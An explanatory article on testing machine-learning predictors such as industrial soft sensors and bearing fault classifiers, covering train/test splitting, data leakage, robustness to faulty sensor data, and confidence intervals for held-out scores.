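# Testing a trained model on unseen and partly unusable data, and what the results say about readiness for industrial use

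## What the two tests measure

A predictor is a computer model, fitted to recorded examples, that estimates a quantity or a class from new inputs. Hospitals use predictors to read X-rays, lenders to judge the risk of default, and factories to estimate quantities that no instrument can measure quickly enough. Before a predictor is used in a plant or a vehicle, its makers usually report two tests. In the first, they score the model on data not used to build it. In the second, they score it on data that is partly missing, wrong or useless, and compare the result with the score on intact data. Robustness and readiness for use are separate claims that need separate evidence, but makers often offer good results on these two tests as proof of both.

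An imaginary chemical plant has to keep the concentration of its product within limits. The laboratory measures the concentration, but its results arrive hours after each sample is taken. Twenty sensors report temperatures, pressures and flows every few minutes, so the plant's engineers fit a model, called a virtual sensor or soft sensor, that estimates the concentration from those readings. Each of the twenty input streams is a channel. Published studies use similar setups. In *From Sensor Readings to Predictions*, Budka, Eastwood and colleagues estimated a product concentration in a debutanizer, a distillation column that removes butane, using three years of records from 85 sensors. In several versions of the model, they kept only the 20 sensors that correlated most strongly with that concentration. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that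 tests virtual sensors under sensor faults. One of its nine datasets comes from a simulated chemical plant with 33 input variables and one concentration to infer.

### Fitting a predictor and scoring it

Each training record pairs a list of twenty readings, x, with the laboratory's value for the same moment, y. A loss function L puts a number on each mistake, for example the squared difference between the estimate f(x) and y. The engineers would like to minimise the expected loss over everything the plant will produce,

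$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}[L(f(x), y)],$$

but they cannot compute it, because they do not have the distribution from which readings and concentrations come. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, a study of fault diagnosis in bearings, set out the usual substitute: the fitting procedure adjusts the model's parameters until the average loss over the training records is as small as it can make it.

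That average underestimates future error because the procedure has adjusted the parameters to these records, including any accidental errors the laboratory made in them. For example, a linear model with twenty channels has 21 parameters, one weight per channel and a constant. Suppose that the true relation is linear and that the laboratory's values scatter around it independently with variance σ². With n training records, the expected squared error is σ²(1 − 21/n) on those records and σ²(1 + 21/n) on fresh laboratory values taken at the same readings. For 210 records, these are 0.9σ² and 1.1σ². For 21 records, the model reproduces every training value exactly, but its expected squared error on fresh values is 2σ².

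More flexible models have no such simple formula. Schmidt (2023), in *Testing for Overfitting*, explains that the standard statistical results, by which a sample average approaches the true mean, do not hold when a model is scored on its own training data. The *Generalization* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* attributes this to the model's dependence on which records happened to be in the training set. A separate test set has no influence on the model, so the model's average score on it is an ordinary estimate of its true mean score.

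Developers therefore split their records into three sets that do not overlap. They use the training set to fit the parameters and the validation set to make choices that fitting does not, such as the type of model or its size. They fit one model per option and keep the one with the lowest validation error. That error also tends to understate the model's error on new data. If ten candidates were equally good, the lowest of their ten validation errors would still tend to fall below their common error by chance. So the developers keep the test set out of training and every choice, and use it once, at the end.

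In practice, developers often use the test set to choose a model. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of robustness in machine learning, write that the model put into use is usually the candidate with the lowest test error. Vieira and colleagues call selection by test score unsound because it is a form of leakage, in which information from the test reaches the model's design. The argument about the ten candidates supports them, since a test set used to pick the winner has become a second validation set.

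### The same-source assumption

A held-out score estimates future error provided that test cases and future cases are independent draws from the same source, a condition statisticians call "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed). The University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* treat the test score as a Monte Carlo estimate, which approximates a large average by random sampling. LORIA's *Estimating the risk with a test sample* relies on independence to guarantee its result.

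Both halves of the condition are hard to meet with data from a chemical plant. Concentrations in a distillation column change gradually, so a record taken at noon is nearly the same as the one taken at eleven, and a test record that falls between two training records is hardly unseen. When Budka and colleagues had their model use changes since the previous hour instead of levels, its mean absolute error (the average size of a miss) fell from 227 to about 42 in the units of the data.

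The source of the data also changes over time. IEEE's overview *Soft Sensors* lists catalyst deactivation, fouling and changes of product grade as causes of the drift that makes soft sensors perform worse in production. For the debutanizer data, Budka and colleagues selected 20 sensors using the first thousand training records, then repeated the selection using the latest thousand. Using the latest records cut the test error by 13 to 18 per cent, which suggests that different sensors had become informative in the meantime.

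A distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build and test a model and the data the model receives in use. Some shifts affect only the inputs. In a hot summer, for example, the cooling water is warmer, but a given set of readings still goes with the same concentration. Others change the relation between inputs and output, as when an ageing catalyst yields less product at the same temperature. Checking statistically that two sources with many variables have the same distribution takes vast amounts of data, as Freiesleben and Grote note, so developers mostly justify the assumption from knowledge of the domain. For the virtual sensor, somebody who knows the plant has to justify it.

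Failing sensors also cause a distribution shift. A tester who feeds the model unusable data creates such a shift on purpose, and so knows exactly what changed.

### Unusable data

The twenty channels can fail in different ways. If the cable to a thermometer breaks, channel 4 may deliver nothing or a placeholder such as −1. In *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022) count the placeholder as a missing value too, since it shows only that the reading is absent. The flow meter on channel 9 may stick and repeat its last reading, and the pressure gauge on channel 12 may drift upwards a little every day. Brandt and colleagues point out that corrupted readings like these may stay inside the valid physical range while being systematically misleading, so a simple range check does not catch them. All three are sensor faults, meaning that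 the measurement fails while the physical process continues as before.

Other data are unusable even though every instrument works. Channel 15 is at the far end of a long pipe, so it measures liquid that passed the other sensors twenty minutes earlier. Budka and colleagues corrected such delays and reduced their error by only 1 to 3 per cent in models of the concentration, but by 16 per cent in a model of its hourly change. Channel 20 records the air temperature in a storeroom accurately and without delay, but that temperature has nothing to do with the product. Whole records can also be unusable, such as those from a shutdown, when all twenty sensors read correctly but the plant is making nothing.

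Bad records in the training data and bad inputs during use are separate problems. Budach and colleagues corrupted the training data, the test data or both, and compared fifteen algorithms. The published version, *The effects of data quality on machine learning performance on tabular data* (Mohammed, Budach and colleagues, 2025), compares nineteen. In the earlier version, missing or inaccurate test inputs did more damage to regression models, which estimate a number, when the training data had no such faults. Classifiers could train on data with just under 40 per cent of the values missing and lose little performance. The likely explanation is that a model fitted to records containing the placeholder −1 can learn a suitable response to it, whereas a model fitted only to complete records treats −1 as a very low reading. Results in real plants would probably be worse, because the researchers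 removed values completely at random, while real sensors tend to fail for a reason, for long periods, and sometimes just when the process is in trouble.

Errors in the target, here the laboratory's value, most need checking in the test set, because predictions are scored against those values. Budach and colleagues found that when 40 per cent of the test labels for one task were wrong, a classifier appeared worse than a trivial baseline. Cleaning the test data can also distort a score. Nevin (2025), in *The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning pipelines*, fitted over 6,000 regression models to census and holiday-rental data and found that how the test data are cleaned can matter far more than how the training data are cleaned. Part of this effect may come from the scoring, because some of the methods delete incomplete rows and so change which cases are scored.

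A channel that is always useless poses a much easier problem than one that fails now and then. Given enough records, fitting gives the storeroom thermometer on channel 20 a weight near zero, and the ordinary held-out test already covers it, because the channel is just as useless there. The flow meter on channel 9 predicted the concentration well for as long as it worked, so fitting gave it a large weight. In a linear model with weight w₉, a stuck meter shifts the estimate by

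$$w_9 \times (\text{recorded flow} - \text{true flow}),$$

and nothing in a clean training set pushes w₉ down in preparation for that day. A demonstration that the model ignores channel 20 is therefore no evidence about channel 9.

### Defining robustness

Freiesleben and Grote define robustness as a relation with four parts. There is a target, the thing that should stay stable; a modifier, the thing that changes; a domain, the range of changes under consideration; and a tolerance, the largest movement of the target that is still acceptable. Write T for the target in its initial state, T_m for the target after somebody has set the modifier to m, D for the domain, d for a measure of distance and α for the tolerance. Then the target is robust if

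$$d(T, T_m) \le \alpha \quad \text{for all } m \in D.$$

Brandt and colleagues apply this to virtual sensors by requiring that a stated change in the input move the output by no more than a stated tolerance. "Robust to sensor failure" is therefore an incomplete claim, because it specifies neither the change nor the tolerance. A complete claim for the imaginary plant would be that the estimated concentration moves by at most 0.2 percentage points when any one of the twenty channels sticks at its last reading for up to an hour. This claim does not cover two channels sticking, or one drifting for a month. No claim can cover everything, since any model performs worse under some conditions.

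The words "for all" make the definition strict. If nineteen channels can stick without harm but the twentieth shifts the estimate by five points, the claim is false, even if the average over the channels is good. A tester also has to decide whether to limit the change in the estimate or the change in its absolute error. Limiting the change in the estimate is stricter. If the estimate moves by at most α, its absolute error can grow by at most α, but an estimate can move from well above the true value to well below it without changing the size of the error.

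A model can be stable and still be useless. One that always returns the average concentration from its training data never changes its estimate, so it satisfies the definition for every fault and every tolerance. Freiesleben and Grote therefore require a model to do well on new cases from the original source before an analysis of its robustness means much. The estimate also shouldn't stay the same under every change of input. It should respond when the reading on channel 9 falls because the flow has fallen, but not when the reading falls because the meter is faulty. The reading may be the same in both cases, and then only the other nineteen channels and the recent history contain any information about which has happened.

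### Three claims

Three claims about the virtual sensor should be kept separate: that it works on new cases, that it tolerates bad inputs and that it is fit for production. A held-out score supports the first claim, as long as the new cases come from the same source. Freiesleben and Grote consider success on such cases necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Yet according to *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, current evaluations mostly measure robustness by ordinary performance scores such as accuracy. These scores can be misleading. Among the six types of model that Brandt and colleagues tested without any special hardening, the most accurate on clean data deteriorated most under simulated faults, relative to its own clean error.

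The second test is needed to measure tolerance of bad inputs, and a pass covers only the faults and severities that the tester applied. Production use requires this tolerance and good performance on unseen data, along with qualities that neither test measures. Budka and colleagues, some of whom work at the chemicals company Evonik, count a soft sensor as successful once it runs in the plant's online system and the operators accept it. Operators want to trace a wrong estimate to its cause, and they have to run the model without a specialist at hand. They also want steady estimates, because following a jumpy one means constantly adjusting the process. They would rather have no estimate than a completely wrong one. The estimates must reach the control system in time, and somebody has to update the model as the plant changes, as IEEE notes.

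*Comprehensive Analysis on Machine Learning Approaches for Interpretable and Stable Soft Sensors* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports significant gains in accuracy but continuing difficulty with stability in changing industrial conditions. This problem extends beyond process engineering. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) gives several reasons why benchmark results transfer poorly to the real world. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model for diabetic eye disease that matched certified ophthalmologists during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because the clinics had taken them in poor light.

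## Choosing test data the model has never seen

A test record can be absent from the training set and still closely resemble the records in it. At the chemical plant, a noon record is hardly new if the training set includes the records from eleven and one o'clock. A record from next spring is newer because the catalyst will have aged by then, and so is a record from a second plant of the same design, because it comes from different instruments and pipes. A low error on the noon record is little evidence that the model will be accurate on either of these.

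Engineers have to decide what will be new when the model is in use: the time, the part, the batch, the machine or the site. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. They count dependence between training and test records as leakage unless the claim concerns cases with the same dependence. For example, developers may test a model on further scans of patients in its training data if doctors will use it only on those patients, but the same test involves leakage if doctors will use the model on new patients.

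Each way of splitting the records supports a different claim and takes different records away from training.

| Held out for the test | Claim the score can support | Cost in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Records drawn at random | The model can fill gaps in a period it already covers, such as the hours between two laboratory samples | Only the test records themselves |
| The latest period | The model will work on the near future of the same plant | The most recent records, often the most useful ones |
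| Whole parts or batches | The model will work after a replacement or on the next batch | Every record of each held-out part, which hurts when there are few parts |
| Whole operating conditions | The model will work at loads, speeds or flows absent from training | A piece of the operating range |
| Whole machines or sites | The model will work in another installation | Often half the data or more, since few firms have records from many installations |

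### From raw records to a locked test set

The first step is to write down the claim that the test should support. For the virtual sensor, it might be "The model will estimate the concentration in this plant over the next six months, including after a change of catalyst." This claim covers two new conditions, a later period and a fresh charge of catalyst. Finding the unit to hold out in the archive can take some work. Vieira and colleagues point out that factories usually file vibration data by sensor position and often do not record which bearing was installed there. In that case, they suggest holding out whole sensors or groups of neighbouring sensors, because a sensor also picks up vibration from neighbouring bearings.

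Splitting data by unit keeps all of a unit's records in the same set. *Joint Remaining Useful Life Prediction and Capacity Estimation of Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2026) splits one of its datasets by battery cell, with 41 cells for training, 43 for validation and 40 for testing. The test cells came from a 2018 batch and the others from 2017, so the score also reflects how well the model handles a different batch.

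Many models take short windows of a signal as input, and developers often let the windows overlap. If they cut the windows before splitting the data, the same raw readings end up in both the training and test sets. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) instead divides the raw signal into chunks, assigns each chunk to one set, and only then cuts windows within the chunks. No reading can then appear in both sets, although two chunks from the same machine may still end up in different sets.

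The validation set needs to be chosen as carefully as the test set. *When Linear RUL Labels Disagree with Vibration Degradation* (2026) reserves one bearing in five for testing under each operating condition, but draws its validation windows at random from the other four, and warns that the validation error is optimistic. The test score remains unbiased, but the developers may still pick the wrong model, because random validation windows favour the candidate that best memorises the training bearings.

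Where the model will estimate something in the future, every training record should also be older than every test record. In *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring water quality, sensors report every second or two, so neighbouring records are almost identical. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached a macro-F1 of 0.976 under a random split and 0.341 under a chronological one. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed cases with false alarms, averaged over the classes. The chronological score comes from a single run, but no plausible variation between runs would explain the difference.

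The simplest way to split data by time is to make a single cut. *Causal feature selection framework for stable soft sensor modeling* (2026) does this in its debutanizer example, training on the first 1,350 of 1,496 labelled samples and checking the model on the remaining 146. However, a single cut tests only one stretch of operation, which may resemble the weeks before it. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) raises this concern about its own data, which cover one ship in one year.

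Splitting the data at several dates gives a broader picture than a single split. *Adaptive-Sensorless Monitoring of Shipping Containers* (2025) uses 16 splits, each time training on everything before a given month and testing on that month. This matches how the company would retrain in practice. A journey leg enters the training set only if it ended before the cut-off date. The chemical plant needs a similar rule because its laboratory results arrive hours late, so the result for the evening sample doesn't exist yet at a midnight cut-off.

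Another option is to assign whole blocks of time to the training and test sets. *Neural Conjugate Aggregation* (2026) uses seven-day blocks separated by 36 hours, the shortest delay after which the model's errors no longer correlate measurably. This keeps every season in the training set, but the model also trains on weeks that follow the test week, so the score is better evidence of how the model will do in an ordinary week than of how it will do next year. To test whether the model works in a season it hasn't seen, developers can hold out a season, as a Bosch study of vehicle data did.

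Suppose the virtual sensor's archive covers three years and six charges of catalyst. The engineers could train candidate models on the first four charges, use the fifth to choose between them and test the chosen model on the sixth. The test data would then come from a later period and a different charge of catalyst than the training data. However, the model would not be trained on the most recent year, when the plant was most similar to how it is now.

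The engineers should compute anything they need from the data only after the split. Scaling needs a mean and a spread for each channel, and imputation (filling in missing values) needs typical values or a small model. They take these from the training set and apply them unchanged to the validation and test sets. They should also use only the training set to choose which channels to keep. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, notes that a chronological split alone does not keep the test data unseen, because windows may straddle the boundary, or developers may fit the scaling to all the records or set alarm thresholds on the test data.

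The inputs also need checking, because a channel may contain information the model would not have when in use. In the first release of AquaSense-ICS, all 28 inputs were either the columns that defined the labels or altered copies of them, and a random forest scored 0.996. A daily average of channel 7 in the chemical plant would be a subtler case. For a sample taken at nine in the morning, the average includes afternoon readings, taken after the operators had seen the laboratory's result and adjusted the flow. Filling a gap on channel 9 by drawing a line between the readings before and after it has the same defect, because the running model would not have the later reading.

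Last, the engineers lock the test set. Someone outside the modelling team can keep it, with a note of the error measure and the date of the one planned run. Teams are often less strict. In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), one engineer describes pooling the images from several vehicles and splitting them 70 to 30 at random. Another attributes leakage to constant re-splitting, which left the team with no valid test data. Repeated use of a test set makes the score less reliable, to a degree that depends partly on the size of the set.

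### One trained network, two test sets

Rolling bearings carry the shafts of motors, pumps and fans, and a damaged one changes the machine's vibration. Researchers have for years reported near-perfect scores for models that diagnose the damage from a vibration signal, often using recordings from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU). *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) describes how technicians cut small pits of several sizes into the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball, then recorded each damaged bearing at all four motor loads. The dataset contains only one pair of healthy bearings.

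Researchers who split these data by load put the same bearings in both the training and test sets. Rosa and colleagues report an earlier comparison by Hendriks and others, in which the best networks classified 95 per cent of cases correctly under a split by load and 53 per cent under a split by pit size, which also separates the damaged bearings. But changing the split also changes the training set, and a model with fewer bearings to train on may do worse even if the old test had no leakage.

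Many comparisons of this kind leave it unclear whether leakage or a shortage of training data explains the difference in error. *Charging Phase Health Indicators for Battery State-of-Health Estimation* (2026) reports an error about 119 per cent higher on average when a whole battery was held out than under a random split. Leakage may have made the random-split error too low. But there were only four batteries, so each model tested on a held-out battery had three to train on, and the higher error might be too pessimistic for a model trained on many.

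Vieira and colleagues designed their study to separate the two explanations. They began with simulated data, for which they knew the best possible score. They simulated 48 bearings, half healthy and half faulty, with 40 samples from each bearing. Every sample consisted of 51 numbers. Three of them averaged 1.5 for a faulty bearing and 0 for a healthy one. The other 48 identified the bearing and had nothing to do with faults. The seventeenth of these, for instance, averaged 8 for bearing 17. All the numbers had random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

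On a new bearing, the identity numbers are no help. The best rule is to average the three useful numbers and call the bearing faulty if the result exceeds 0.75, halfway between 0 and 1.5. The average of three such numbers has a standard deviation of 1/√3, so the threshold lies 0.75√3, or about 1.3, standard deviations from either mean. The rule is then right with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{1.5\sqrt{3}}{2}\right) \approx 0.9030,$$

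where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. No classifier can expect to do better than 90.30 per cent on new bearings.

On fresh samples from the training bearings, logistic regression, a linear classifier, scored above this ceiling. The ceiling applies to new bearings, whereas here the model could link the signal from bearing 17, for example, to the faulty label it had in training. A decision tree limited to three successive splits could not memorise many bearings and scored lower. On new bearings, the tree scored higher than logistic regression whenever the training set had at least four bearings, so a developer who relied on the leaky test would have chosen the wrong model. The researchers built a strong identity signal into the simulation, so it shows that such a reversal can happen, but not how large the effect is in real machines.

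They used recordings for that. They kept the trained network fixed and changed only the test set. They formed twelve groups from the Case Western data, one for each combination of three pit sizes and four loads. Each group held three signals, one from a bearing with a damaged inner ring, one from a bearing with a damaged outer ring and one from a bearing with a damaged ball. For each group, they trained a network on that group alone and tested it on two sets. One set contained the same three bearings at the other three loads. The other contained the bearings with different pit sizes, which the network had not been trained on.

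With the frequency spectrum of the signal as input, the network achieved an AUROC, averaged over the three types of damage, of 99.96 per cent on the first test set and 64.34 per cent on the second. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen case with the fault a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing yields 50 per cent, so 64.34 per cent is poor.

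The same trained network produced both scores, so a smaller training set cannot explain the gap. Pit size can explain some of it, because the new bearings also had pits of a size missing from training. Two other datasets, from universities in Paderborn and Ottawa, do not link each bearing to a particular pit size. The table gives the average AUROC in per cent, again with the frequency spectrum as input.

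| Test recordings | Case Western | Paderborn | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bearings | 64.34 | 61.25 | 90.21 |
| Training bearings at another load, speed or stage of damage | 99.96 | 92.27 | 94.15 |
| Training bearings, repeated run under the same condition | not tested | 100.00 | not tested |
| Later part of the training recordings | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

Every form of leakage raised the score in all three collections, but by very different amounts. The Ottawa researchers recorded each bearing when it was healthy and then at two stages of damage. Recognising a bearing therefore doesn't reveal whether it is damaged, which may be why a change of stage caused so little leakage in the Ottawa collection.

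Splitting data by operating condition leaks information into the test set because a bearing keeps its peculiarities when the load changes. If a bearing has only one label in the data, a model can get the label right by recognising the bearing instead of the damage. Vieira and colleagues looked for this in a network trained on one Case Western group by comparing, across all the signals, the values of the fifteen internal features with the greatest weight for each type of damage. The values were similar for the same bearing at all four loads but inconsistent between bearings with the same damage. The network scored perfectly at the other loads. On new bearings, its AUROC was 94.8 per cent for inner-ring damage, 78.7 per cent for ball damage and 53.9 per cent, close to guessing, for outer-ring damage.

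Holding out an operating condition is sensible because motors change load, and a diagnosis that works at only one load is of little use. If maintenance crews also replace bearings, the test needs new bearings as well. *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026) correctly describes its Case Western results as a test of changed operating conditions, not of independent bearings. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) reports that an audit found overlapping windows in the training and test sets of its original random split. The study then held out a whole operating condition, which removed the overlap but, on the Case Western data, left the same bearings in both sets.

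These habits are widespread. Of 18 papers from 2025 that Vieira and colleagues examined, eight split their data at random, nine split by operating condition, and one did not describe its split. Seventeen of the 18 reported results of 97 per cent or more. The sample is small, and only ten of the papers were chosen at random, all from one journal. But older reviews support the same conclusion, and one found designs open to this bias in 40 of 41 papers that used the Case Western data. Practice has begun to change, and *FreqCondNorm* (2026) splits its data by bearing.

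Bearing-wise scores can be respectable. In separate experiments with tuned models and 100 different splits, the best averages were 93.12 per cent for Ottawa, 79.56 for Paderborn and 85.06 for Case Western. The Case Western score came from a random forest with hand-made features, which beat the neural network by more than ten points. An engineer would still hesitate to install the random forest, because when set to catch 90 per cent of the damage, it raised false alarms in 27 to 42 per cent of the cases without that fault, depending on the type of fault.

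The Ottawa data also indicate how much performance is lost when bearings are held out of training. There are five bearings for each type of damage, and the researchers trained on one, two, three or four of them while keeping the total number of training samples constant. The average score rose with the number of bearings, so recording the same bearings for longer is no substitute for recording more of them. But training on four leaves only one bearing per type of damage for testing. Developers can ease this conflict by holding out different bearings in turn, training a new model each time and averaging the scores.

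### A pipeline at flows it was not trained on

For a leak detector, the operating condition can be the right unit to hold out for testing, because an operator may leave a model on one pipeline for years while the flow changes. Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines*, re-examined a detector from their own research programme that had a reported accuracy of 100 per cent. Its data came from a six-metre pipe loop carrying air and water. Two sensors measured the pressure, and the model had to distinguish between no leak, one leak and two leaks.

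The original test used later data from the same flow conditions as the training set. When Suleiman and colleagues split the data this way for 15 combinations of air and water speed, the model classified 93.3 per cent of the windows correctly. They then tested it on each combination after training it on the other fourteen. Accuracy fell to 59.1 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. On the nine combinations in the original study, it was 50.9 per cent. The model raised an alarm in 34.1 per cent of the windows without a leak and missed the leak in 10.2 per cent of the windows with one. Eight other types of classifier reached at most 61.6 per cent accuracy.

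The original model also received the true flow speeds as inputs, which a plant may not be able to supply. The researchers changed the split and the inputs separately to measure the effect of each. Performance fell by 30.7 percentage points with the new split, and by another 3.5 when the flow speeds were removed.

The data contain only one 30-second recording for each combination of flow and leak, so the 93.3 per cent was measured on later seconds of the training recordings, much like the bottom row of the bearing table. Some of the drop may be due to a new recording rather than a new flow, and only repeated recordings at the same flow could separate the two effects. The researchers also had to infer the flow speeds for six of the fifteen combinations. They warn against applying the laboratory rig's error rates to a real pipeline.

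A leaky split can also spoil the second test that makers report, the one with degraded data, by supplying a score on clean data that the model would never reach in use. In the original study, accuracy stayed at 99 to 100 per cent when the researchers added a little noise. When Suleiman and colleagues added noise to the training and test data under the stricter split, accuracy stayed between 58.5 and 59.1 per cent. Noise barely changed the accuracy in either study, but under the stricter split the detector was wrong about two times in five.

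### How common leakage is, and which kinds matter

Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews in which researchers had looked for errors in their own fields. Their 2023 count was 294 papers with leakage, from 17 fields. The running list they keep at Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers from 30 fields by May 2024. They sort the cases into eight types under three headings. The first covers training and test sets that are not cleanly separated, either because there is no test set or because researchers processed the data or selected inputs using both sets together, or left duplicates in both. The second covers inputs the model should not have, such as a prescription for blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure. The third covers test sets that do not represent the cases in the claim, because the test data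 are older than the training data, are not independent of them or come from a biased sample.

The total is a count of known cases, not a rate. Reviewers found problems in 156 of 171 papers on law, but in 18 of 122 in one review of neuroimaging. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their figure as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* calls the roughly 650 papers a vast underestimate. The list has no entry for bearing diagnosis, so the total leaves out the affected papers in that field.

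Leakage can mislead researchers about which method works best. Kapoor and Narayanan re-analysed studies of civil war prediction in which complex models appeared to beat logistic regression by a wide margin. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models had no substantial advantage.

Some kinds of leakage affect test scores much more than others. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, introduced them one at a time into correct procedures on 2,047 public datasets and measured the change in AUROC, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fitting the scaling to all the records, the textbook example of leakage, made no measurable difference. Choosing the best of ten models by their test scores added 0.040 on average, and reporting the best of ten random starts added 0.045. On 14 datasets with real timestamps, splitting the data randomly instead of chronologically added 0.023.

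Roth's ranking suggests that an auditor with little time should ask how the developers chose the model before asking about scaling. The ranking does not carry over directly to a plant, because most of the datasets consist of independent rows and Roth leaves open how the results apply to grouped data, such as repeated recordings of one machine. The bearing and water-quality results suggest that the split matters most there, with losses many times larger than any of Roth's averages.

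### Signs of leakage in a report

A reader without the data or the code can still look for warning signs of leakage in the report. None of them proves it, since some problems really are easy.

- The report does not explain the split, or it describes a random split of records that follow one another in time or come from a few machines.
- It gives the number of records but not the number of independent units. The original pipeline study had 1,647 pressure observations per sensor, which came from 27 recordings.
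- The score is better than the measurements allow. If the laboratory's own random error has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, a virtual sensor cannot be expected to have a root-mean-square error below 0.1 against new laboratory values.
- The score drops steeply when the developers hold out larger units. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) predicts which lines of a program will be removed. Its measure of correct ranking was 0.83 when the test held out files, about 0.75 when it held out whole commits (sets of changes saved together) and 0.72 when it moved forward in time. Holding out entire projects gave the lowest score, but that answers a different question, whether the model works on a project it does not know.
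- A method that learns nothing general does well. In *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics* (2026), 56.9 per cent of the solar cells in a random test set had a duplicate in the training set. A plain lookup table had a mean absolute error of 2.643 per cent. With the duplicates out of the way, its error rose to 3.793 per cent, the same as for always predicting the training median.
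- A model trained on shuffled labels beats chance, or another model can tell from the inputs which machine a record came from. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) lists the former as a symptom of selecting inputs on all the data, and the latter as a symptom of having one subject on both sides of the split.
- An input would not exist yet at the moment of prediction, or somebody used it to define the label.
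- The developers created artificial extra records, for example to balance rare and common classes, before they split the data.
- The report compares many models on the test set, presents the best score as the result and mentions no separate validation set.

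## How much a held-out score can prove

Suppose a model that inspects parts misclassifies 25 of the 500 parts in its test set, and its developers split the data cleanly and by the right unit. The measured error rate is 5 per cent, but another 500 parts from the same production line would probably have produced a slightly different figure.

### Confidence intervals and the rule of three

If the parts are independent, a measured error rate p̂ from n parts has an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval of

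$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

For 25 errors in 500 parts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate runs from 3.1 to 6.9 per cent. If the developers repeated the test many times with new parts, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true error rate. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many parts. The interval for a virtual sensor's mean absolute error is calculated the same way, using a standard error equal to the standard deviation of the individual absolute errors divided by √n, where n is the number of errors measured.

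The formula is unreliable when errors are few. With no errors, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the model were certain to make no errors on new data. The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this by using exact binomial probabilities. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) used it to test image classifiers in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* and noted that with 10,000 images the interval extends at most one percentage point either side of the measured accuracy.

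Suppose that 60 of the test parts are defective and the model catches all of them. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of seeing no miss is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is 4.9 per cent. The test is therefore compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a model that misses about one defective part in twenty. A single miss among the 60 parts would raise the limit to just under 8 per cent. For n cases without a miss, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

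Only defective parts count towards this limit. To show that the miss rate is below 1 per cent, the developers must test about 300 defective parts without a miss, and to show that it is below 0.1 per cent, about 3,000. They also need a reliable way to notice misses. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Inspectors on a production line will never find a miss if they re-examine only the parts that the model rejects.

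### Many windows from few machines

These calculations assume independent cases. Windows of vibration data from one machine share its mounting, its wear and its sensors, so a model that gets one of them wrong will often get the others wrong too. The intra-cluster correlation ρ measures this similarity. It is the share of the total variance in the scores that comes from differences between machines. With m windows from each machine, the variance of the average score is larger than it would be for independent windows by a factor called the design effect,

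$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Dividing the number of windows by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For example, 2,000 windows from 20 machines, 100 from each, with a correlation of 0.5 between windows from the same machine, have a design effect of 50.5. They therefore carry about as much information as 40 independent cases. If the model classifies 90 per cent of the windows correctly, the interval is roughly 90 ± 9 per cent. Treating all 2,000 windows as independent would wrongly give 90 ± 1.3 per cent.

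Longer recordings from the same 20 machines hardly increase the effective sample size. It would be 36 with ten windows per machine instead of 100, and would approach 20/0.5, or 40, with endless recordings. If all the windows from a machine had identical scores, one window from each machine would be enough. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* makes the same point about patients who attend the same medical practice.

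Even a small correlation within clusters matters when the clusters are large, and a vibration sensor can supply 1,000 windows in an afternoon. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives an example with ρ = 0.01. The standard error grows by 4 per cent with 10 observations per cluster, by 41 per cent with 100, and to more than three times its size with 1,000.

Testers can also compute the wider standard error directly from the scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) does so for tests of language models in which several questions concern the same passage of text. For the machines, the tester subtracts the overall average from the score of each window and adds up the differences machine by machine. If D with the subscript c is the total for machine c, and n is the number of windows, the standard error is approximately

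$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}.$$

The standard error grows when most windows from a machine score below average, or most score above, because their differences from the average add up instead of cancelling. With only 20 machines, the standard error is itself a rough estimate. A simpler check is to calculate one score per machine and see how much the 20 scores differ.

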